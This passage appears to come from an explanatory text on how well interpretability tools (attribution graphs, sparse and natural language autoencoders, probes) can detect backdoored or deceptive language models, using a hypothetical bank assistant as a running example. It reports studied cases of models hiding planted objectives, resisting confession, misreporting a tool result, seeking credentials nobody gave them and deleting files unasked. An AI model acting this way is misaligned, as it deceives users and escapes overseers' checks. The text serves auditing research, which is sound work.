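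The copy can therefore lack a mechanism that the original has. Suppose the bank's assistant has a backdoor that makes it reveal account details when a customer types a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in one in a million training inputs. A copy without the backdoor would match the original on the other 999,999. Training would put almost no pressure on the copy to include the backdoor, and omitting it would barely lower the usual accuracy score.

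Interventions solve part of this problem. In the Dallas case, researchers found the Texas and California features in the replacement model, but swapping them made Claude Haiku 3.5 itself answer "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if the replacement model had misrepresented how Claude found the answer. But researchers can only run this check on a mechanism they have found. They cannot suppress a backdoor that is missing from the replacement model, so finding no problem there is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, even setting aside how much of the model the analysis covered.

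### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente et al.), a method that describes activations in ordinary English. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns the activations at one token into a short explanation, and a reconstructor estimates the activations from that explanation.

The two parts start from guesses. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both parts on these lists, because without them the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They then trained the parts together to minimise

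$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the original activations, $z$ the explanation and $R(z)$ the reconstruction. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer, and a penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the first stage. The usual score is the share of variance in the activations that the reconstructions recover. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage, and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished versions for three Claude models.

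This procedure doesn't reward explanations for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't even require them to be readable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that the reconstruction score is still the main criterion users apply.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the score guarantees little about whether an explanation is true. The post compares two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One was trained in the normal way. For the other, Claude was told to make every statement in its initial guesses false. After full training, the normal version recovered 70% of the variance and the other recovered 68%. A grader judged 7.6% of the normal version's claims true of the text, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

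One likely reason is that the last part of an explanation, which describes the final token, contributes most to reconstructing the activation. Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to lie, and an autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's guesses still recovered 67% of the variance. Training did remove some faults. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess, the verbaliser stopped repeating it within 100 steps, since a sentence that never varies doesn't help distinguish activations.

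An explanation can also give true information without raising the score. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* with activations that are equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly says "left or right" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor can do no better on average than it would without the explanation, and the verbaliser gets no reward for it.

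### How often the explanations are false

Lek and colleagues examined the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and checked them against the text the target model had read. In another test, a language model had to pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates, using only the explanation.

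| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The explanations contain many invented details, but they also contain enough information to identify what comes next almost every time. For example, the explanation for a passage about the performer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, correctly indicated that a real name would come next but gave several wrong ones.

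*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) separates these two abilities more directly. In its experiment, the true account of an activation won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. Against fluent accounts with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56% to 64% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. An explanation can therefore be excellent for identifying the activations it came from but nearly useless for deciding whether a particular claim in it is true.

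The version for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that Anthropic's grader accepted 64% of this version's claims about the theme of a text, 28% of those about people or things mentioned in it, and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that most false claims were at least related to the text, and that claims which recur over neighbouring tokens are more often true. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify any single claim.

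Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. When Lek and colleagues reran the procedure on three open models, made-up claims and bad writing became more common as reconstruction improved. In the normal version of the Qwen experiment, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. The open models are much smaller than Claude, which may explain the difference.

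Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the explanations by adding a short final training stage in which a language model rewarded accurate statements. When they applied the reward throughout training, false claims fell mainly because the explanations became vague.

All of these error rates come from comparing explanations with the text, because there is no ground truth for what a model represents internally. The comparison is imperfect, since a claim can be false of the text but true of the model. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian before anything in the message suggested it. Those mentions were correct about the model, but discarding every claim the text didn't support would have removed them.

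### Predicting new cases

An explanation that accurately describes what a model is doing should help people predict what the model will do in new cases. This matters more to the bank than whether the explanation reads well, because the bank wants to know how the model will treat next month's customers.

Bazzani and Mossing built such a test around misleading hints. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one question with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the hint and asked again to see whether the hint had caused the mistake. A language model then had to judge whether the hint was the cause, using the explanation of Qwen3-8B's activations. Performance improved during the first 100 steps of training but not over the next 400, and none of their changes to the method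 raised it much. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several techniques that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

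The method does better at recovering things that a model has inferred but doesn't report. Given essays by native speakers of nine languages, Qwen3-8B identified the writer's native language more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the essays themselves, for almost every wording of the question. It also identified the age of blog authors and the period of old books more accurately from the explanations.

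Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Without access to the data that had created the motive, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them. Success doesn't prove that each explanation was faithful to its activations, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the misbehaving model and may have drawn a correct answer from its own weights instead.

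### Whether agreement between methods is enough

Defenders of these methods can accept most of these criticisms and reply that nobody should rely on a single explanation. Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and tries to confirm findings by independent means before fully trusting them. An explanation, a circuit analysis and an intervention that all support the same conclusion are unlikely to all be wrong.

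The Russian replies are the best evidence for this view. The explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Reading a training example doesn't require interpreting activations, so this confirmation doesn't share the weaknesses of the method that prompted the search.

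The explanations and the circuit analysis agreed less fully when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a calculator tool's output. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. A circuit analysis supported this, finding that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". But the explanations also referred to deception at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The circuit analysis confirmed where the number came from but did not settle the question of deception, which would matter most to a bank.

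A third experiment used the autoencoder to intervene on the model. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They edited the autoencoder's explanations, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty. They then converted the original and edited versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added pattern contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would to a new instruction. They think the experiment shows that the activations influence the choice, but not whether they amount to a belief, a record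 of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. The effect was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

More experiments of the same kind wouldn't settle this. Suppose three experiments each have a 90% chance of succeeding if the explanation is right and a 50% chance if it is noise. Three successes favour the explanation over noise by a ratio of $0.9^3 / 0.5^3 \approx 5.8$. But if a rival explanation also gives each experiment a 90% chance of succeeding, the ratio between the two explanations is still 1 after a hundred successes. Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to Anthropic's evidence on evaluation awareness, because a pattern that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks could produce the same results.

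An experiment can distinguish between competing explanations only if they predict different results. If the auditors think that the bank's assistant copies fees from the account record, and somebody suggests that it has memorised the price list, they can change a fee in the record and see whether the assistant quotes the new fee or the old one.

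## Partial explanations and searches that find nothing

Even a true explanation usually covers only part of a model. Suppose the bank's auditors have traced several circuits in the assistant, confirmed each one by intervention, and found that none of them causes it to mislead customers. They report that their search found no dangerous mechanism. How much this should reassure the bank depends on how much of the assistant they examined and how often a search like theirs finds a dangerous mechanism when one exists.

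### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour or computation that an analysis has examined. It is hard to reduce to a single number because a search can be incomplete in several ways at once. Auditors examine only some of the inputs customers might type, some layers of the network and some positions in the text, and their tools capture only part of the information at those positions.

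In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave one of the few published estimates of how much interpretability methods explain. They ran the Dallas experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Their main tool was the attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another while the model answers a particular prompt. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

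Even a graph that gives insight has gaps. Where the replacement model's activations differ from the original's, the researchers add an "error node", which makes up the difference but has no interpretation. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and treat them as fixed. A graph of the bank's assistant could therefore show that it quoted a fee from an old price list without showing why it used that list instead of the account record.

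It can also be unclear whether a gap in an explanation comes from the tool or the model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme in about half of the rhyming poems by Claude that they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word.

For sparse autoencoders, the closest measure of coverage is the share of variance in the model's activations that they reconstruct. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unreconstructed, and natural language autoencoders leave 20% to 40%. But the amount of variance is a poor guide to how much it matters. An autoencoder, like a replacement model, could miss a rare backdoor and still score almost as well.

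A search can also miss things because it samples only part of a response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised various tests by reading explanations of its activations at 50 random tokens in each response. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, this method found awareness less often than the model's own writing did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and remarks about a test made up only a small part of them. If such a remark takes up 20 tokens out of 4,000, 50 random draws have a 22% chance of including any of it. Sampling more tokens might not have been enough, because the explanations right next to the remarks did not mention a test either. It would also have taken a lot of compute, since Anthropic reports that the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains.

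Barez and colleagues point out that researchers cannot easily estimate how much of a model's computation an explanation leaves out, because they don't already understand that computation. Their example is small networks that learned group operations, a type of mathematics that includes adding hours on a clock face. A 2023 study proposed an explanation of how these networks worked, a 2024 study argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 study found that both were incomplete. The networks are far smaller than a chatbot, yet specialists still had trouble recognising when an explanation was complete.

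### What 30% coverage is worth

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computation. To see what the report is worth, assume that the search finds a dangerous mechanism in the examined part 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Assume also that danger is as likely to lie in any one part of the computation as in any other. The search then catches 27% of dangerous models ($0.3 \times 0.9$) and returns a clean result for the other 73%. If the bank starts with a 10% chance of danger, the odds formula gives

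$$P(D \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.73}{0.1 \times 0.73 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.075$$

So an excellent search that covers 30% of the assistant and finds nothing lowers the chance that the assistant is dangerous from 10% to 7.5%. With the same detection rate and full coverage, the chance would fall to 1.1%.

Lindsey and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that if their own methods failed to find a problem, this would probably justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

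A clean result also helps the auditors decide where to look next. If the assistant is dangerous, there is now a 96% chance ($0.7 / 0.73$) that the mechanism lies in the 70% they have not examined. Searching the same 30% again, even with a new method whose errors are independent of the first method's, would lower the chance of danger only from 7.5% to 7.2%, whereas searching a different 30% equally well would lower it to 4.9%.

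Models often do the same thing in several ways at once, but these calculations treat a dangerous mechanism as one thing in one place. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they investigated. When they asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, a pathway that depended on his name and a more general one set off by the word "sport" both raised the probability of "basketball".

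Parallel pathways make a problem easier to notice. If three separate pathways each produce the dangerous behaviour, and the search has an independent 27% chance of finding each one, it finds at least one 61% of the time. A search that finds nothing then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 4.1%.

Redundant pathways make a behaviour harder to remove. Auditors may disable one pathway and declare the behaviour gone while another still works. Barez and colleagues warn that a backup pathway may emerge only after the first is disabled. Analysis of the model's normal operation wouldn't reveal such a pathway, because it would have been inactive. Evidence that one circuit is sufficient to produce a behaviour therefore doesn't show that it is the only one that can. If auditors disable a circuit that makes a bank's assistant misstate fees, they need to test the assistant again and look for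 new pathways.

### Whether danger is as likely inside the search as outside

The 7.5% figure depends heavily on the assumption that danger is spread evenly. The search catches a share $0.9q$ of dangerous models, where $q$ is the probability that a dangerous mechanism, if there is one, lies in the part the auditors examined. This probability equals the coverage only if the auditors' choice of where to look was no better or worse than random.

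| Chance that a dangerous mechanism lies in the examined 30% | Dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 27% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 72% | 3.0% |

There are decent reasons to expect a high $q$. Auditors look first where they expect problems, so a team worried about misquoted fees will start with the parts of the network that handle fees. Complex deception might also need the kind of organised computation that interpretability tools are best at finding.

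Interpretability tools mostly find what is common, cleanly represented and easy to label. Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that picks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious properties, finds that none of them contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. The team would miss any feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless description. In the bank's assistant, a feature labelled "polite reassurance" might do more to mislead customers than any feature labelled "lying".

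Past repairs also lower $q$. If the supplier has used the same tools on every version of the assistant and fixed whatever they found, the remaining problems are mostly ones the tools can't find. A capable model might also learn to spread a computation over many components or represent it in another form that resists analysis. Barez and colleagues suggest this could happen once interpretability methods are published or in use. In either case, the examined part could be the safest part of the model, and a clean result there would provide little evidence about the rest.

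Nobody can settle the value of $q$ by argument, so researchers need to measure how often real searches succeed.

### Auditing games and benchmarks

The most direct way to estimate a detection rate is to train models with known flaws and count how many of them auditors find without being told what they are. In an early success in 2024, researchers used probes on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger like the one that switched on vulnerable code, and showed that activations can reveal a behaviour that ordinary tests miss. But those researchers knew the models contained a backdoor, whereas the bank's auditors don't know whether there is anything to find.

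In 2025, Anthropic made the task more realistic with an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. They then taught it to exploit 47 of the flaws and conceal why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. All four teams examined the same model, so the result shows how much auditors differ but is weak evidence of how often an audit would catch other flaws.

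Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. A real flaw might come from very little data, or from no particular data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the same model to automated auditors, some of which could not search the training data, and trained the interpretability tools only on general text. In that experiment, auditors that had natural language autoencoders but could not search the training data succeeded at most 15% of the time.

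Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. In an earlier study, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. An autoencoder may have no feature for a concept that was rare in its training text. If the bank's assistant has learned a trick that nobody has written about, the list of features could lack an entry for it.

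The choice of layer also mattered. Explanations from natural language autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model flaws. Explanations from those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them. Auditors who examined only the later layer could have truthfully reported finding no sign of the hidden objective.

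If an audit with a 15% success rate and no false alarms found nothing, the bank's estimate would fall only from 10% to 8.6%. This probably understates the audit's value, because auditors had to identify the underlying motive to succeed. Auditors who noticed chocolate in every recipe without working out why would have failed the game, but they would have been very unlikely to report that they found nothing.

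Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

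The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The best tool, which did not examine the model's internals, raised this to 58%. It used another language model to write many text fragments for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target was more likely to reveal its training.

Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, which directly penalised revealing answers, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success overall, to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time following them up.

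Sometimes a tool found good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A coverage figure for the tool would not reflect this failure, because the tool had covered the relevant concept. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might well have followed the hint.

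Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Assuming no false alarms, a clean audit would lower the bank's estimate from 10% to 5.1% at the higher success rate and to 8.0% at the lower one. The bank doesn't know which type its assistant resembles, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the same uncertainty applies to future frontier models.

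The benchmark also doesn't provide the false-positive rate needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Every target had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew it, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. An investigator that makes ten guesses about every model will produce many false leads, so someone has to check each guess before it counts as a finding.

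### Anthropic's four stress tests

Developers can test their own procedures the same way. As of April 2026, Anthropic had run four exercises in which it applied parts of its real auditing process to models it had deliberately misaligned. The audits caught the problem in the first three and missed it in the latest.

Three detections in four is a rate of 75%, but four trials are very few. The usual exact method takes as its lower limit the detection rate $p$ at which three or more successes in four would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

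$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.19, \qquad 1 - p^4 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.99$$

The 95% range for the detection rate is therefore about 19% to 99%. If the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers a 10% chance of danger to 8.2% at the low end of the range, 2.7% at a detection rate of 75%, and 0.1% at the high end. The four exercises don't establish whether a clean result nearly rules out danger or barely changes its probability.

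The count depends on what qualifies as a separate case. Anthropic's notes list the latest exercise and four earlier pieces of work, some of which involved several models. In one of the earlier pieces, an automated method identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had given a model through its instructions. Counting every model or behaviour separately gives 15 detections in 19, which narrows the range to about 54% to 94%. A clean result would then leave a chance of danger between 4.8% and 0.7%. These ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because the 19 cases are not independent. For example, ten of them used the same underlying model with different instructions, and a method that works on one may well work on the others.

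There is even less evidence about false alarms. In one exercise the auditors cleared both harmless models, but two models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. An audit that wrongly flagged 84% of harmless models would still clear both 2.5% of the time. In another exercise, a brief review found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models and milder problems in the four models meant for comparison. Anthropic attributes the milder problems to how it trained the comparison models.

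More importantly, the exercises tested whole audits, which combine conversations, simulated tasks, human judgement and sometimes interpretability. A detection therefore doesn't show that interpretability contributed anything. Anthropic credits an automated behavioural audit in two of the earlier pieces of work. To find out what interpretability adds, a developer would have to run the same audit with and without it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their automated auditors.

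### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

All of these rates come from planted flaws, and natural flaws may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues think their own models may be too easy to audit. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly easy-to-interpret part of its activations, while a flaw that emerged throughout training could be more diffuse. They also found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations, so how a flaw is planted affects how easy it is to find, even when the behaviour is the same.

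Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that the bias can go the other way. They argue that a test model should resemble its original in everything except the planted behaviour, and they checked two published collections against this standard. One contained versions of a small Gemma model with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged these versions, which kept 86% of the unmodified model's score for ordinary conversation and scored only 47% on a measure of whether their written reasoning looked like that model's.

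Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with the same rules, using pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples to imitate. This repaired much of the damage. They then tried several interpretability tools, including the logit lens, which converts a model's activations partway through the network into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. The logit lens improved most at identifying the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

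A similar pattern appeared in 19 versions of a one-billion-parameter model from another collection, where the logit lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. An auditor might therefore fail on a test model because crude training had damaged it, and do better on an undamaged model with the same flaw. But some of the models trained on documents had the opposite problem, because their activations on unrelated web text revealed the planted subject. These are correlations in very small models, so they are more a reason for caution about test results than a way to correct them.

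How easily a flaw is detected also depends on whether whoever planted it tried to hide it. Anthropic chose the behaviour in its latest exercise to be hard to detect, and it had worked hard to hide the objective in the 2025 auditing game. An accidental flaw has no designer trying to hide it, although a sufficiently capable model might hide it. The bank therefore can't treat a detection rate on planted flaws as an upper or lower limit for natural ones. It can put more trust in a rate that stays similar across several ways of planting flaws, but the rates in *AuditBench* vary by more than a factor of two.

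### Whether interpretability can prove absence

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that foreseeable progress would not make interpretability reliable enough to rule out deception in a system much more intelligent than people. Nanda was responding to a popular argument, which he had once accepted, that only interpretability can reveal whether an AI is honest. On this view, a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

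Nanda agrees that outputs can mislead, but argues that faulting behavioural methods for this holds them to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no record of what a model computes to check their results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd heuristics and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the cleaner structure, but isn't sure. To show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, researchers would need to know how much of the model they have to understand, which might be 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

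Finding a deceptive mechanism can be strong evidence that a model is misaligned, because other researchers can examine and test the mechanism. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety, since that conclusion has to cover the whole model, including everything the tools missed. Nanda is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is aligned.

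Researchers might be able to leave out the unexplained part of a model instead of trying to prove that it is harmless. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part. But a reconstruction can carry information missing from its labels, for instance in the exact strengths of its features, so the part that researchers think they understand might still contain something harmful. This approach is also a long way off for models where a quarter of prompts yield useful graphs.

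Nanda's conclusion applies only to superhuman systems and to very high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. It is a forecast that Nanda holds with limited confidence, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find methods that nobody has thought of. Nanda does not want to abandon the field. Interpretability can be less accurate than other methods and still be useful if it sometimes catches what they miss.

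Suppose that behavioural tests catch 70% of dangerous models and raise no false alarms, so passing them lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 3.2%. An interpretability search then catches 30% of dangerous models, also without false alarms. If the search and the tests miss models independently, a clean search lowers the chance to 2.3%. If the search only catches models that the tests would have caught anyway, the chance stays at 3.2%. The value of a clean search therefore depends on the search's detection rate among dangerous models that pass the behavioural tests, which may be lower than its overall detection rate.

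Some evidence suggests that this number is above zero. One of the models in *AuditBench* was biased against AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator identified this bias in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that use only prompts and replies, so interpretability added a lot to ordinary chat but wasn't needed when a better behavioural method was available. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and none of the interpretability tools helped reveal this.

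Internal readings can also add to what a model writes. The forum post *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* examines language models that monitor other models for cheating on tasks. On some datasets, natural language autoencoders revealed what a monitor knew about the cheating better than its direct verdict did. The monitor's written reasoning was even more useful, but sometimes one source worked where the other failed, and the post suggests that combining them may work best. This supports the idea that internal readings provide a partly independent signal, although cheating that a monitor has already noticed is probably easier to detect this way than a deceptive aim that a model is hiding.

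### Stating what was searched

Barez and colleagues propose a rule for reporting searches that find nothing. Researchers should state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, which tools they used and what those tools are bad at. They should then limit their claim to what they searched. Barez and colleagues give the example of reporting that no deception circuit was found among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claiming that none exists. If researchers searched a replacement model, their claim should be about that model.

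The rule takes little effort to follow, and it prevents the common mistake of repeating a careful negative result as a general statement of safety. It also lets readers notice when two clean results come from the same small part of a model. Barez and colleagues add that mechanistic analysis should never be the only evidence, and recommend combining it with behavioural tests, adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification.

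Researchers can describe a search precisely and still not know how well it works. The top 10% of attribution scores might cover most of what matters in one behaviour and very little in another, and if the scoring method is wrong, the ranking is wrong too. When researchers can't measure how much there is to find in total, they should say so and describe the search in units they can count, such as prompts, layers, tokens and features.

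The bank should also ask for results on test models. Suppose the auditors report that they read explanations from one layer, at 50 tokens in each of 2,000 conversations about fees, and found no sign of an intention to mislead. They add that the same procedure caught 22 of 40 test models that misquote fees and wrongly flagged 3 of 40 that don't. If those rates carry over to the assistant, a clean result is about twice as likely from a safe assistant as from a dangerous one, and it lowers the chance that the assistant is dangerous from 10% to 5.1%. Without the test results, the bank would know what the auditors had searched but would have little basis for judging how much a clean result should change its estimate.

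## When a warning sign inside a model should cause alarm

Suppose the bank's auditors find that a feature labelled "deception" was strongly active while the assistant was answering a customer's question about an overdraft. The assistant may have been lying, but there are several other explanations.

### What an active deception feature can mean

The assistant may have been reading about deception, perhaps because the customer had pasted in a warning about scam emails. It may have been representing someone else's deception, such as a customer's false claim that a card never arrived. It may also have considered misleading the customer and decided against it, or actually misled the customer. The bank counts only the last of these as a failure.

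Auditors can test whether a feature represents the topic of deception or an actual case of it by varying the words and the facts independently. They give the assistant a fraud-prevention leaflet in which nobody lies, and a message with no words like "fraud" in which a customer denies a purchase that the account record confirms. A feature that tracks only the topic will be active on the leaflet and inactive on the message.

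Auditors can distinguish the assistant's own deception from somebody else's by changing who lies. In one set of conversations, the customer lies and the assistant answers truthfully. In the other, the customer is honest and the auditors instruct the assistant to misstate a fee. If the feature is equally active in both sets, it represents deception in general and is not evidence of what the assistant intends. The same comparison also distinguishes reading about deception from considering it.

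Auditors can compare the reply with the account record to see whether it is false. They can also restart the conversation at the point where the feature became active and generate the reply a hundred times. If every reply gives the right fee, the assistant may have considered lying but appears unlikely to do it. A wrong fee could still be a mistake, so to call it a lie, auditors also need evidence that the assistant had represented the correct fee.

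Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a large-scale version of this sorting. Researchers chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude models then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then read the most worrying of those that remained.

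Some of the remaining transcripts were ambiguous. In one, the model had to delete some files but, because of a bug, had no tool for deleting them. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it planned a workaround, which turned out to be valid. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding a model during training for ignoring a limit it represents as moral might teach it to ignore other limits.

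### Warning signs that act as brakes

Auditors can suppress the feature to see whether the lie stops. If it does, the feature presumably helped to cause the lie, but Anthropic's experiments on early versions of Mythos Preview show that such results can be hard to interpret.

In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials that nobody had given it. Researchers found that either strengthening or weakening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made this search less common. With the feature weakened, the model worked on the task by ordinary means without considering the search. With it strengthened, the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase in feature strength made the bad action more common, but a larger increase made it rarer.

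According to Anthropic, such features represent both an action and its wrongness, with weak activation bringing the action to mind and strong activation making the disapproval dominate. If so, a strongly active warning feature may help stop the model from acting, and a developer who trained the feature to stay inactive could remove that restraint. Anthropic says it never used feature activations directly as a training signal.

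Patterns linked to emotions had even less intuitive effects. When researchers steered the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed", it deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow a rise in the positive patterns and a fall in the negative ones. In these tests, an auditor who treated "paranoia" as a warning and "relaxed" as a good sign would have been wrong about both.

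### How many flags are right

Suppose the auditors have dealt with all this and built a good probe. It flags 95% of the conversations in which the assistant deceives a customer and only 1% of the honest ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, a million conversations divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
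| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{95}{10{,}094} \approx 0.94\%$$

So more than 99% of the flags are false alarms. A flag is still strong evidence, because it raises the chance that a conversation is deceptive 94-fold, from 0.01% to 0.94%, but deception is so rare that it remains unlikely even then. For half the flags to be right, the probe would have to wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 honest conversations.

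A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the probe's. With the same error rates as the probe, it would send the bank's staff about 90 of the deceptive conversations and 100 of the honest ones, and the staff could read all 190.

The number of flags is also very weak evidence of whether the assistant ever deceives anyone. An honest assistant would produce about 10,000 flags in a million conversations, give or take 100 by chance, and one that deceived 100 customers would produce about 10,094. One flagged conversation that a person has read and confirmed as deceptive is much more informative than the total.

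The share of correct flags depends on how common deception is where the auditors use the probe. In tests that tempt the assistant to lie, perhaps one conversation in ten is deceptive, and 91% of flags would be right. If only one conversation in a million is deceptive, about one flag in 10,500 would be right. Both figures assume that the probe still wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. That is optimistic for the tests, because they contain a lot of talk about secrets and rules.

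### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

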